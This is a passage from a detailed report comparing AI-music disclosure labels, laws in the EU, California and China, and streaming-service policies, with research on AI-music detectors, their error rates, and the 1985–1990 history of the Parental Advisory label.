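|---|---|---|
| Industry labels | How much of the performance AI supplied, and how important it was | The recording's supplier declares and the streaming service displays, both voluntarily |
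| Article 50(2) | A system generated the content or altered it beyond standard editing | The AI company |
| Article 50(4) | Realistic AI content could deceive its audience | The musician or company that used the AI |
| California | A publicly available generative system created or altered the audio | The AI company, and certain large platforms from 2027 |
| China | An AI service generated content, or someone published it | The AI company, the uploader and the platform |

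The rules depend on different facts about a song, so its label under one set doesn't determine its label under another. A streaming service that found the watermark of an AI string generator would know that AI had contributed something, but not whether humans sang the lead. If it found an "AI-Generated" label, it would not know whether the track was techno, which probably needs no deep-fake notice in the EU, or a song with a star's cloned voice, which does need one.

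Even the two systems that vary their wording do so for different reasons. The industry chooses between "generated" and "assisted" based on the amount of human performance, while China chooses between "is", "may be" and "suspected" based on the strength of the evidence. Under China's rules, a wholly synthetic song that lost its metadata during distribution could carry the same "may be" notice as the record with a few AI strings, if both musicians declared their use of AI.

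A distributor that wanted one upload form for all of these rules would have to ask separately which parts AI performed, which tools produced them, and whether any part imitates a real person or could pass for one. The July definitions help only with the first question.

### When the correct icon is not enough

The industry labels and the law differ most when a session singer uses AI to sound like a star. If "AI-Assisted" is the correct label for her recording, a fan who knows what the white tile means will conclude that a human performed the lead vocal, and will naturally assume that the human was the star. EU law requires the musician to disclose the deep fake clearly, but here an accurate icon would reinforce the false belief that the disclosure is meant to correct. A band that used a clone of a star's voice only for backing vocals would have a similar problem. In both cases the musician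 would need to add a more specific notice, such as a line beside the title stating that AI imitates the star's voice.

Neither tile would satisfy China's standard on its own. A text notice in an app must mention both AI and generation or synthesis, while the tiles contain only the letters "AI" or "ai". Writing the label out in Chinese would meet this requirement for "AI-Generated" but not for "AI-Assisted", which doesn't mention generation or synthesis.

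The industry labels also leave out cover art and videos. If a record company puts an AI-made photograph of a real singer on the cover, or a realistic digital double in the video, EU law may still require a notice, because Article 50(4) applies to images and video as well as audio.

A musician's declaration also cannot replace the AI company's mark. Even if a producer labels every track correctly, the company whose generator she used would break the law in Europe and California by leaving the generator's output unmarked.

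### Where the icons go further than the law

The industry labels would disclose AI use in many songs for which Western law requires no visible notice, including the techno instrumental and the song with AI strings. In California, music streaming services probably have no duty to show AI notices, so on those services the icon might be the only sign that the singer in the second or third recording is artificial.

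The definitions also apply to the finished recording, after the producer has mixed and edited it. Article 50(2) and California's duty on AI companies cover only the generator's output. That works for a song made entirely in Suno, but not for one that a producer assembles from twenty files. Someone who knows the session can still identify the parts made by humans, even if every watermark has disappeared.

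The July definitions make no exception for amateurs. The EU's deep-fake rule exempts a hobbyist's cloned-voice song, but the song would qualify for the same icon as a professional release if it reached a streaming service that had adopted the industry labels.

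## Have streaming services adopted the industry labels?

No major streaming service appears to show the two industry labels. None had announced plans to show them by 13 July, and since then Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube Music and TIDAL have each introduced or announced their own measures. Boles (2026), in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*, compared the main services on 24 November and did not mention any that displays the black or white tile. The comparison did not look specifically for the tiles, so it could have missed a small service that had adopted them, though a large one would probably have announced it.

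The eight organisations started later than some streaming services. Clubic's *Des labels IA bientôt sur Spotify, Apple Music et les plateformes* (2026) pointed out the next day that Spotify, Apple Music, Deezer and TIDAL already had transparency or detection systems, which differed greatly from one another.

| Service | What gets a label | Who supplies the information | Other reported consequences |
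|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify: AI Credits | Parts of a song made with AI | The artist, through a record company or distributor | None |
| Spotify: AI Persona | Artist profiles with a realistic AI-generated identity | The artist or Spotify's reviewers | No recommendations by default |
| Apple Music (label planned for late 2026) | Music, artwork and videos with a material AI-made portion | Record companies and distributors | None |
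| YouTube Music | Songs created primarily with generative AI | YouTube's technology and its music partners | None |
| Deezer | Fully AI-generated music | Deezer's software | No recommendations or editorial playlists |
| TIDAL | Fully AI-generated music | TIDAL's detection system and distributors' metadata | No royalties; removal from 9 December |

### Spotify's credits and badges

Spotify has two systems, and neither puts a general AI label on a song. The first, AI Credits, began in April. Artists can declare through their record company or distributor that AI contributed to the lyrics, vocals, instrumentals or production, according to iMusician's *Tidal Bans All Fully AI-Generated Music, Aims to Delete 27M Tracks*. Spotify shows this in the song's credits. Disclosure is voluntary, and Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* quotes Spotify's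 warning that a missing credit "doesn't mean AI wasn't used". In August Spotify said it was receiving tens of thousands of AI credits a day, though one song may carry several.

The second system, the AI Persona badge, covers artist profiles whose name and pictures present a photorealistic person who does not exist. *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI* (Carman, 2026) gives the example of the Velvet Sundown, a fake band whose creators distributed AI-generated photos of its imaginary members as its streams took off in 2025.

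Spotify has let artists declare an AI persona since 11 August and planned to show the badges from mid-September. Its staff also review profiles that have reached a certain audience size. If they conclude that an undeclared identity is probably artificial, Spotify labels the profile "Likely AI Persona", and the artist can appeal. Spotify leaves music by AI personas out of its editorial and algorithmic recommendations unless a listener shows an interest, for example by following the artist.

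Spotify's help page *AI Persona Badging* acknowledges that the badge gives listeners no reliable information about the music. A musician who sings and plays everything herself but uses a realistic AI-generated face would get the badge and lose recommendations, even though her recordings need no industry label. If she instead generated whole songs with Suno and released them under her own name and photograph, they would count as "AI-Generated" under the July definitions, but she would get no badge.

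### Apple's tags for suppliers

Apple Music has the most detailed system, which depends entirely on suppliers to disclose AI use. They can separately tag the recording, the composition, the artwork and the music video. The composition tag covers lyrics as well as melody, according to The Decoder's *Apple puts AI disclosure responsibility on labels and distributors*. The industry labels cover only the recording.

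Apple has not set a percentage for the "material portion" of AI-made content that calls for a tag. While the tags were still optional, Apple wrote in its technical specification for suppliers that "if omitted, none is assumed", Gadget Hacks reported. Its system therefore treated suppliers who forgot the tag the same as those who had used no AI.

Apple's August email announcing that the tags would become compulsory also refers to music "primarily derived from a generative AI service", a phrase that Complete Music Update's *Apple Music to start labelling tracks ‘Made With AI’* (2026) calls very much open to interpretation. Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026) quotes more of the passage, in which Apple uses the phrase to define "AI-platform-generated" content, one kind of content that suppliers must tag. The general test is still whether AI generated a material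 portion of the content, so the label could apply to much more than songs made from a prompt.

Apple's single "Made With AI" label would cover many songs that the industry divides between "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted". Boles said on 24 November that Apple was still moving towards that label.

### YouTube Music and Deezer

On 14 October YouTube Music announced a label for the screen shown while a song plays. *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen* (Li, 2026) reports that the label applies to songs "created primarily using generative AI", including those where a model created the composition and the vocals. YouTube identifies these songs using its own technology and information from its music partners. The label also appears on videos that use the song in the main YouTube app, according to The A.V. Club's *YouTube to start sticking labels on AI-generated music*.

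This is close to the industry's "primary portion", and YouTube might classify many songs the same way. But under the July definition, an AI lead vocal is enough on its own, whereas YouTube's example combines vocals with composition. YouTube also hasn't announced an equivalent of "AI-Assisted".

Neither Li nor The A.V. Club reports any effect on royalties or recommendations. A label may still hurt an artist, though. Music Business Worldwide mentions a peer-reviewed study from March that found listeners engaged less deeply with music labelled as AI-generated, even when a human had composed it.

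Deezer's tag covers only fully AI-generated music. Deezer excludes these tracks from recommendations and editorial playlists, and in October it said users would be able to hide them from search by the end of 2026.

### TIDAL moves from a label to a ban

TIDAL began with a policy much like Deezer's. In June it announced that from 15 July it would put an "AI" badge on wholly AI-generated tracks and stop paying royalties on them. It would also bar musicians who uploaded such tracks directly from selling them to fans through the service. Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* reports that TIDAL acknowledged debate over whether music from properly licensed models should earn royalties.

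On 24 November TIDAL went further and said it would delete wholly AI-generated tracks from 9 December. It expects to finish by the start of 2027 and to reject 80,000 to 85,000 new tracks a day. Boles says the ban covers music made entirely with tools such as Suno, Udio and Google's Lyria, and mentions no exception for licensed models. TIDAL would therefore also have to delete songs that people generate with the models Suno developed with Warner and BMG.

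TIDAL said that 43% of the tracks it received over the previous 90 days were wholly AI-generated. It also said that 96% of its tagged tracks had not been played in three months and that 94% came from Suno. It expects to delete about 29 million tracks, but only about 27 million carried its tag in November. New tracks delivered before 9 December could account for just over a million of the difference.

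TIDAL's ban makes a label mostly unnecessary for songs made from a prompt, but the ban covers a much narrower category than the industry's "AI-Generated" label. TIDAL keeps tracks that a human artist still writes, performs or produces, so a human-written song with an AI lead vocal can stay, and TIDAL has announced no label for it.

### Other services with bans

Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, banned AI music in January. Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) reports that the ban covers music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI, so despite the headline, it also applies to some partly AI-generated songs. A song with an AI lead vocal would probably break the rule, while one with quiet AI strings might not. Bandcamp also prohibits using AI to impersonate other artists or styles, and asked users to report violations.

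Qobuz also bans fully AI-generated music, according to Stereogum. Beatport, an electronic music store, announced its own rule in August. Boles cites a report that Bandcamp was the only platform besides TIDAL with a ban, but this omits Qobuz and Beatport.

Beatport's policy comes closest to the industry's two categories. Beatport said it would ban fully AI-generated songs and tag AI-assisted ones, so listeners would see a label on AI-assisted music, which most services ignore. Stereogum does not connect the tag with the July definitions, though, and Beatport's criteria could easily differ from them because the July wording fits programmed electronic music badly.

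Amazon Music had announced nothing by late August, Stereogum noted, and Boles's November comparison lists no policy for it.

### How a disclosure reaches the service

A streaming service needs information about AI use in a form its systems can read. The standards body DDEX sets formats for the data that record companies and distributors send with recordings. In September 2025, Spotify said it was helping to develop a DDEX standard for AI disclosures in credits, according to Briefly, a news aggregator.

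An independent artist normally answers questions about AI on a distributor's upload form. The distributor sends the answers to each streaming service with the audio and other metadata, and the service may show a credit, change how it pays for the song, or do nothing. In *TIDAL Stopped Paying AI Music on July 15*, Interspace Music told artists that the disclosure field in this delivery now determined whether a release kept its royalties. That somewhat overstates the field's role, because TIDAL also uses automatic detection. From 9 December, TIDAL will reject deliveries whose metadata says the track was made solely with generative AI, so a distributor that honestly discloses this will lose the sale immediately.

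Spotify's credits don't give enough information to choose between the two industry labels. A song with an AI lead singer and a song with an AI choir behind a human lead would both carry a credit for AI vocals, but the first is "AI-Generated" and the second is "AI-Assisted". Likewise, a credit for AI instrumentals doesn't distinguish a key performance from a background part.

The supplier would also have to choose and send the category. This would need only one extra field with two possible values, so the technical obstacle is small. But the service would still have to rely on the supplier's interpretation of "key" and "primary".

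Apple's tags add another set of terms. A distributor that serves both Spotify and Apple has to report an AI vocal to Spotify as a contribution to the vocals, and for Apple it has to decide whether that vocal makes up a material portion of the recording.

### One song, several labels

The table shows how these policies would apply to four recordings if suppliers declare AI use honestly and detection works. The human-written song in the second row also has a human band.

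| Recording | Industry label | Spotify | Apple Music, once labels appear | YouTube Music | Deezer | TIDAL from 9 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only instrumental | AI-Generated | AI credit | Made With AI | AI label | AI tag | Removed |
| AI lead singer, human song | AI-Generated | AI credit | Made With AI | Uncertain | Probably none | None |
| AI strings behind humans | AI-Assisted | AI credit | Uncertain | Probably none | None | None |
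| AI lyrics, human performance | None | AI credit | Probably Made With AI | Probably none | None | None |

The services agree most about the instrumental, although the consequences range from a line in the credits to deletion. They disagree most about the human-written song with an AI lead singer. The industry classes both as "AI-Generated", but Deezer and TIDAL look for music that is wholly AI-generated, and this song has human players and a human writer. If Deezer or TIDAL applied its current penalties to everything in the industry's category, the songwriter and the band would lose recommendations or royalties because of the AI vocal.

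Apple would probably label the song for its AI-written lyrics, which the industry labels don't cover. A fan who saw "Made With AI" on Apple's service might reasonably think that software was singing. The same recording would probably have no label on YouTube Music.

### The reasons services give

Spotify said listeners dislike finding out that a seemingly human artist is AI-generated, and YouTube said its listeners had asked for transparency. Deezer has publicised surveys in which most respondents wanted labels, along with its figures on fraudulent streams.

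TIDAL gives more weight to the effect on musicians. *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs* (Landymore, 2026) quotes its complaint that impersonation diverts streams and royalties from artists, and that the volume of AI tracks makes it harder for subscribers to find the music they want. Bandcamp also cited its commitment to artists to justify its ban, calling itself an "artist first platform" (CMS, *AI-Generated Music*, 2026). The parts of Apple's email quoted in the press explain who must supply the tags but not why Apple wants to display them.

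Spotify's August announcement mentions neither a legal duty nor the industry labels, which were then a month old. The statements journalists quoted from YouTube and TIDAL don't mention either one. This would be consistent with the services acting mainly for commercial reasons, since EU law does not require them to label other people's songs. YouTube is a partial exception, because California's platform rules will very likely cover it from January. But those rules depend on marks in the file rather than on whether AI made most of the song, so YouTube's new label would not be enough to comply.

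The services also have different amounts to lose. Boles argues that TIDAL loses little by banning AI music because almost nobody plays the tracks it will delete, and that a service whose AI music earned real streams would find the decision harder. Some companies have their own AI products to consider. Google owns both YouTube and Lyria, and Spotify is reportedly preparing an AI remixing feature. If listeners used it to add generated parts to existing songs, Spotify would have to decide how to label music made with its own software.

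## Can self-declaration or automatic detection be trusted?

Streaming services' policies give musicians reasons to hide AI use. From 9 December, TIDAL removes tracks known to be wholly AI-generated. Deezer excludes such tracks from its recommendations, and had excluded more than 42 million by October, according to Wendel. Musicians who don't disclose their AI use and aren't caught keep their listeners and royalties.

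In Deezer's 2025 survey, 40% of streaming users said they would skip fully AI-generated music without listening to it (Wendel). Michigan Public cites research by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November, though about a third of people were indifferent.

Musicians who disclose AI use also have a reason to choose the milder industry label. In the 2026 survey reported by Wendel, 54% of people found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. In Australia, "AI-Assisted" tracks can chart and "AI-Generated" ones cannot. A producer who is unsure whether an AI saxophone solo counts as a "key" performance will be tempted to decide that it doesn't.

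### Does an AI label put listeners off?

Experimental results are less consistent than survey results. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) divided 178 people into three groups. One group saw the music labelled as AI-generated, another as soundtracks, and the third was given no information about its origin. Average liking was 2.87 with the AI label, 2.89 with no information and 3.15 with the soundtrack label. The gap between the AI and soundtrack labels is about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The groups did not differ significantly in how emotionally intense they found the music.

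The industry has no label for human-made music, so the most relevant comparison is between the AI label and no label. Participants in those two groups liked the music almost equally, but with roughly 60 people in each, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The March 2026 study of listeners' engagement did find that an AI label had a negative effect.

Research on other media is also mixed. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read one of two stories of about 200 words, labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written, or with no author given. The labels made no systematic difference to average ratings. People enjoyed a story more if they thought it had taken more effort to write, and those who liked AI were more willing to recommend the stories labelled as AI-written.

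The timing of the disclosure may matter more than the label itself. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of pictures, found that people tend to think humans made the pictures they like, whoever actually made them. It also cites earlier evidence that people lower their ratings if they learn that AI was involved after forming a first impression. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), a listening experiment, found that listeners also tended to think humans had composed the music they preferred. Of the 34 people who preferred an AI-generated calm piece, 32 thought a human had composed it, as did 12 of the 19 who preferred an AI-generated upbeat piece.

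If people respond to AI music as they do to AI pictures, an artist might lose more by being found out than by disclosing AI use at the start. That would encourage disclosure only if the artist expected to be found out. These experiments measured opinions, and *Beauty Is Human* has no data on purchases, so it remains unclear how much a label reduces an artist's plays or sales.

### Can listeners spot a false declaration?

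The best-known evidence that listeners cannot tell AI music from human music is Deezer's 97% figure. According to Wendel, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 online between 6 and 10 October 2025, with quotas to match each country's population. Participants had to decide whether each of the three clips was fully AI-generated. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) adds that all three were rock, and that the human-made one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

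The sample is large, but the test used only three clips, and other clips could have produced a very different figure. Someone who tossed a coin for each clip would get all three right 12.5% of the time. If passing required three correct answers, the 3% pass rate is much worse than chance. That suggests at least one clip misled people, perhaps because the AI rock sounded convincing or the old recording sounded odd. Those who failed may have made only one mistake, so the result doesn't mean that people misjudged 97% of the tracks.

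The listening experiment with calm and upbeat music had a similar result. For the calm music, 80.4% of participants took the human piece for AI and 76.5% took the AI piece for human. People had definite but wrong ideas about what AI sounds like. This is a problem for schemes such as ARIA's, which follow up a declaration only after someone raises a credible concern. A listener's impression that a singer sounds artificial is poor evidence, and would also cast suspicion on human singers.

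### How often does AI content get its label?

Nobody appears to have audited how many AI songs on music services are labeled as AI. The closest evidence is about images and videos on social media.

In a March 2026 audit, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67% of Indicator's posts. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images. All except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025, which used 516 posts and found that the platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content.

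Indicator made its test files with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, so its results mainly show whether large companies mark AI content and read each other's marks. AI Forensics, a research organisation, instead examined posts that ordinary users would find in search results. About half of the TikTok posts with AI images carried a label, compared with 23% on Instagram, where the sample was only 13 posts.

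These figures can't be applied directly to music. A song passes through a distributor, which can ask questions and reject a delivery, while anyone can post a picture within seconds. On the other hand, Indicator posted files that were entirely AI-generated, and a song that mixes an AI guitar with human performances gives a platform much less AI material to detect.

### How detectors recognise AI music

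Most song generators work with a compressed version of the music, which a component called a decoder expands into sound. The decoder works in several steps, each of which leaves faint peaks of energy at regularly spaced frequencies. For example, a step that turns 1,000 values per second into 8,000 can leave peaks at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 kHz. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) explains that the peaks' positions depend on the decoder's design and stay the same if a company trains that design on different music.

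A detector finds the peaks by averaging the frequencies over a recording and subtracting the smooth part of the result. It then compares the remaining peaks with patterns it has learned. The method ignores melody, lyrics and style, so it should not flag a human song for being dull.

Automatic detection works extremely well in the laboratory. Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, reproduced an earlier Deezer detector that caught 99.79% of AI tracks and wrongly flagged no human ones. It made more mistakes on shorter clips, wrongly flagging 0.025% of ten-second human clips and about 2% of one-second ones.

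The "AI" tracks in that test were human recordings that the researchers passed through a neural codec, a program that compresses and rebuilds sound much as a generator's decoder does. This gave them pairs of tracks that differed only in the traces the codec left. But the test doesn't measure how well the detector would handle everything people upload.

Detectors are known to struggle with music from generators they weren't trained on. Dugelay and colleagues tested a detector trained on older Suno and Udio songs. Its F1 score, which combines missed tracks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.965 for Suno version 3.5 but 0.36 for version 5, which it had not been trained on. By contrast, Deezer's researchers reported in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025) that their detector recognised 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from a generator it had never encountered,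 though it had been trained to recognise the kind of codec such generators use.

A service can retrain its detector once it has examples from a new model. Dugelay and colleagues trained theirs in under five minutes on ordinary hardware. But detection will lag behind each release, and a service may never obtain examples from a model someone has modified at home.

Detectors can also fail on altered audio, because simple changes that musicians and fans make for ordinary creative reasons can disrupt the pattern a detector looks for. One such change reduced an earlier detector's F1 score from 0.998 to 0.008 on Suno version 5. A new design by Dugelay and colleagues reached 0.986 after training on altered songs. It still performed poorly on a related change, and they had not tested it on several routine steps in music production.

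Editing may also make human music look artificial. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) argues that tests should include edited human recordings, because telling clean AI tracks from clean originals is too easy.

### Songs that are partly AI

Detectors trained only on wholly human and wholly AI music must classify every mixed recording as one or the other. Rigaud and colleagues combined human and AI parts from 150 songs and counted how many of the mixes the standard detector flagged as fully AI-generated.

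| Recording | AI part 12 decibels quieter | Original balance | AI part 12 decibels louder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vocals, human backing | 12% | 55% | 89% |
| Human vocals, AI backing | 97% | 99% | 100% |

The detector would almost always flag a song with a human singer over AI backing as AI, but it would miss nearly half of songs with an AI singer and a human band. AI backing is easier to detect because it usually includes drums, which are strong in the high frequencies where traces of AI generation show up best.

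Rigaud and colleagues found that using software to separate the voice from the instruments, so that each could be tested, spread the AI traces across both parts. When a real singer performed over AI backing, the detector classified the singer as artificial 94.7% of the time. Their better method looks for traces in the full mix and checks whether they are strongest when the voice is loud. This reduced the error to 26.2%, but the true figure could be higher because the separation software had been trained on the same collection of songs.

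Namballa, Rigaud and Hennequin (2026) extended the idea to individual instruments in *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection*. Their system performed well on vocals, drums and guitar, but was less reliable on piano and no better than chance on bass. They note that there is no public collection of mixed recordings made with commercial generators, so they also had to use codec-processed human performances.

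*How Much AI Is in This Track?* (Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the proportion of AI in a recording, defined as the energy of the AI parts divided by the energy of all the parts. If AI strings contribute one unit of energy and the human performers nine, the proportion is 10%. A standard detector typically gave a score of about 0.05 out of 1 until AI supplied half the energy, so it would miss most songs with quiet AI strings. A model trained to estimate the proportion was wrong by 7.6 percentage points on average in a test on 1,792 mixes of 24 songs. The mixes lacked the processing that a professional producer would normally add.

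### What would the errors mean for 100,000 uploads?

Suppose a service receives 100,000 tracks and 44% of them are fully AI-generated, as on Deezer in April. That makes 44,000 AI tracks and 56,000 others. The error rates in this table are assumptions, and only those in the first row are close to the laboratory results.

| Assumed performance | AI tracks missed | Human tracks wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
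|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 0.2% of AI tracks, flags 0.01% of human ones | 88 | about 6 | 0.01% |
| Misses 2%, flags 0.5% | 880 | 280 | 0.6% |
| Misses 20%, flags 2% | 8,800 | 1,120 | 3.1% |

In the middle row, more than 99% of flags are correct. But Deezer's April figures imply about 170,000 deliveries a day, and at that volume the same error rates would wrongly flag nearly 480 human tracks daily, or about 174,000 a year. Each mistake would be embarrassing but correctable for a service that only displays a tag, whereas on TIDAL the musician would lose the release.

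The flags become less reliable when AI music is rare. Suppose the service used the same detector on 100,000 older recordings, of which 1% were AI-generated. It would correctly flag 980 of the 1,000 AI-generated recordings and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

Mixed recordings could cause more errors than either calculation suggests. The 56,000 other tracks include songs that are partly AI. If 5% of the 56,000, or 2,800 songs, had human vocals over AI backing, the detector that Rigaud and colleagues tested would flag about 2,760 of them as fully AI-generated. That is almost ten times the 280 false alarms in the middle row. A service could require stronger evidence before flagging a track, but it would then miss more AI music.

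Dugelay and colleagues, who work with Deezer, warn that a false alarm can irreparably harm a musician's finances and reputation. They say detection scores should support human reviewers rather than trigger penalties on their own. Rigaud and colleagues, who also work with Deezer, want artists to be able to challenge decisions. Deezer sells detection technology, so its researchers have no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate these problems.

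### Can anyone verify "AI-Assisted"?

A service would have to establish that a recording contains enough AI to need a label, and that humans performed the lead vocal and primary instruments. Neither is easy to determine from the audio.

Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues' model estimated that entirely human recordings were 5 to 10% AI, so it could not reliably distinguish a band with no AI from the same band with quiet AI strings. Even a perfect estimate would not determine the right label, because a part's share of the energy does not measure its musical importance. An AI lead vocal might supply 20% of a recording's energy and make it "AI-Generated", while AI-generated background synthesisers could supply 40% and leave it "AI-Assisted".

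Checking each instrument would help more, but someone would still have to decide which instruments were "primary". A detector that is no better than chance on bass also could not verify a funk record built around a bass line.

More fundamentally, detectors look for traces of processing, while the July definitions depend on who performed. In the three studies of mixed recordings, human musicians performed every "AI" part, and the detectors learned to label those parts AI because a codec had processed them. A session singer who uses software to change the sound of her voice could leave the same kind of traces, even though ARIA would count her recording as "AI-Assisted". According to Rigaud and colleagues, some audio-separation software may also leave similar traces, but ARIA treats the use of such software as negligible.

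Automatic detection can therefore contradict an "AI-Assisted" declaration in a clear case, such as a track made entirely with a familiar generator, but it cannot confirm that the declaration is true. An investigator would do better to ask for separate recordings of each part, earlier takes and the studio software's project file. Separate recordings would remove the need for separation software, which Namballa and colleagues identify as the main technical obstacle. Requesting these files might be practical for a disputed hit, but it is hardly practical for tens of thousands of deliveries a day.

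Self-declaration and automatic detection are useful for different recordings. Detection works best on wholly AI-generated tracks, whose makers have the strongest reasons to lie. For recordings that mix human and AI work, a service has to rely mostly on the musician, who at least knows how the recording was made. Apple combines the two methods, using detection as what AppleInsider calls a second layer of oversight.

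### What would a legal mandate add?

A disclosure mandate can increase the penalty for lying. A dishonest supplier may lose a chart position under ARIA's rules, but a public authority can also fine people who have no interest in the charts. How well fines deter lying depends on the chance of being caught. If a self-employed musician faced a maximum EU fine of €900 and the authorities could prove one case in ten, the expected fine for hiding a deep fake would be at most €90, which a moderately successful song could easily earn back.

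To prove its case, an authority would need much the same evidence that streaming services use. If it relied only on a detector's score, it would face the same false alarms, and the musician could cite the researchers' own warnings. It would have a stronger case with records from the generator company, such as the logs that China requires in some cases.

A mandate can also require generator companies to mark their output, as the EU and California do. This makes detection easier because software can look for a deliberate signal instead of an accidental trace. Serra and colleagues report that two leading watermarking systems achieve nearly 100% accuracy on unaltered audio, with almost no false detections. But ordinary distribution can damage a watermark, and if one is missing, someone may have removed it or it may never have existed. Researchers also tend to concentrate on how watermarks are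 removed and neglect how they are forged, though a forged watermark could make a human recording look AI-generated.

The images in Indicator's March audit show that marks can work when both the AI developer and the platform cooperate. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Meta, however, did not seem to be adding the standard metadata to its own AI images. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the results showed companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Harris has an interest in defending the law, but a legal duty does address the problem of companies breaking their promises to mark their output.

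Even universal marking would not make the "AI-Assisted" label verifiable. The two watermarks that Serra and colleagues examined carry 32 and 128 bits, which is enough to identify a file as AI-generated but not to describe how it was made. More detail would require a database that every service could consult, but even that would not show whether an AI part was a "key" performance.

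## What happened when the record industry labelled itself before?

The RIAA has run a voluntary label for decades. From 1985 its members put warnings for parents on some records with explicit lyrics, and in 1990 they agreed on a standard "Parental Advisory" label. Record companies decided which records needed it. Legislators were considering compulsory labels at the time, so this history gives some idea of whether a voluntary label can prevent a law and how well companies keep their promises afterwards.

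### The 1985 agreement

The campaign for warnings began after Tipper Gore, the wife of Senator Al Gore, bought Prince's *Purple Rain* in 1984 and heard a sexually explicit song on it with her daughter. Bomboy (2016) recounts in *Prince, explicit music lyrics and the First Amendment* that Gore and Susan Baker, the wife of the Treasury Secretary, helped form the Parents Music Resource Center (PMRC).

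The Senate commerce committee held a hearing on 19 September 1985. In testimony reproduced in The American Yawp's *Statements from The Parents Music Resource Center* (1985), the PMRC asked for one industry standard that each company would apply to its own records. Tipper Gore said the group did not want government action.

The senators disagreed about whether they wanted a law. In the transcript published as the musician Frank Zappa's *Statement To Congress, September 19, 1985* (1985), Senator James Exon said he might support "some kind of legislation and/or regulation" unless producers and performers cleaned up their act. The committee's chairman, John Danforth, later said the prevailing view was that "nobody is asking for legislation". Zappa, who opposed the PMRC's plan, suggested printing the lyrics so that parents could judge for themselves.

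Six weeks later, on 1 November, the RIAA, the PMRC and the National Parent Teacher Association (PTA) announced an agreement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Recording Industry Agrees to Warn of ‘Explicit Lyrics’*, a company could either put "Explicit Lyrics--Parental Advisory" on an album cover or print the lyrics there. Cassettes had no room for lyrics, so companies could refer cassette buyers to the LP. Artists whose contracts gave them control over the cover could ignore the agreement.

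Each record company would decide what counted as explicit, without guidelines. "What's explicit is explicit," said Stanley Gortikov, the RIAA's president. The 2026 definitions are more detailed, but suppliers still make a similar decision when a song's label depends on the meaning of "key" or "primary".

### Did the Senate frighten the industry?

The agreement came after the hearing, but the companies had already made most of the concession. The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington wives use influence to target sex, drugs in rock music* reported on 23 August that 19 record companies had agreed to put "parental guidance: explicit lyrics" on selected records. Time's *Rock Is a Four-Letter Word* reported that the PMRC and the PTA thought such warnings too mild, but the warning they accepted in November used almost the same words. The main addition was the option of printing lyrics, which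 Senator Gore said record companies had previously turned down.

Political pressure could still have produced the August offer. Baker told The Christian Science Monitor that being in Washington and "married to important men" had helped the cause. But the group had also received more than 10,000 letters from parents and teenagers, so companies had reason to worry about customers as well as senators.

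They may also have been trying to help pass a law they wanted. The RIAA was lobbying for a surcharge on blank tapes and home recording equipment that would benefit record companies. Some observers told Time that the RIAA had accepted warnings to avoid annoying Congress, but Gortikov denied this. Zappa made the same accusation at the hearing and pointed out that three senators on the committee had wives connected with the PMRC. The timing fits this explanation and fear of a labelling law equally well, and neither Zappa nor Time produced direct evidence of a bargain.

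David Geffen, the chairman of Geffen Records, called warning labels censorship and told Time, "They'd have to pass a law before I would do it."

### The state bills and the standard label

Companies applied the 1985 agreement unevenly. Between 1986 and 1990, the PMRC counted 55 releases from major record companies with warnings and 77 without them that it considered offensive, according to Christianity Today's *Lyrics and Labels* (1990). If all 55 deserved their warnings, companies had labelled about 42% of the records that the PMRC thought needed one. But the PMRC was a campaign group applying its own standard, and a company could say it disagreed about what was explicit.

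By early 1990 as many as 18 states were debating compulsory warnings. Many of their bills followed one by Jean Dixon, a Missouri state representative, which required much more than the industry had agreed to:

- a fluorescent yellow sticker warning of lyrics that promoted suicide, explicit sexual acts, murder, morbid violence or illegal drug use
- refunds from retailers for records without the proper label
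- a right to sue artists and producers if an offensive recording contributed to an injury or death
- a ban on under-17s attending concerts where they might hear violent or pornographic performances

In April the RIAA joined the PMRC and the PTA in promoting a standard voluntary label. Ann Lynch, the PTA's president, said lawmakers in 13 states then dropped their bills. Dixon and lawmakers in Maryland, Delaware, Pennsylvania and Florida kept pressing for legislation. Dixon told Christianity Today that record companies had "cut corners" on their earlier promise and that she only wanted to hold them to it.

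The evidence that labelling prevented legislation is much stronger here than in 1985. Legislators were debating actual bills when the industry changed its policy, and most of the states reportedly dropped theirs soon afterwards. But Lynch's organisation was a party to the agreement and had an interest in presenting it as a success. Legislators may also have doubted that their bills would survive in court, or used the agreement as an excuse to drop bills they no longer expected to pass.

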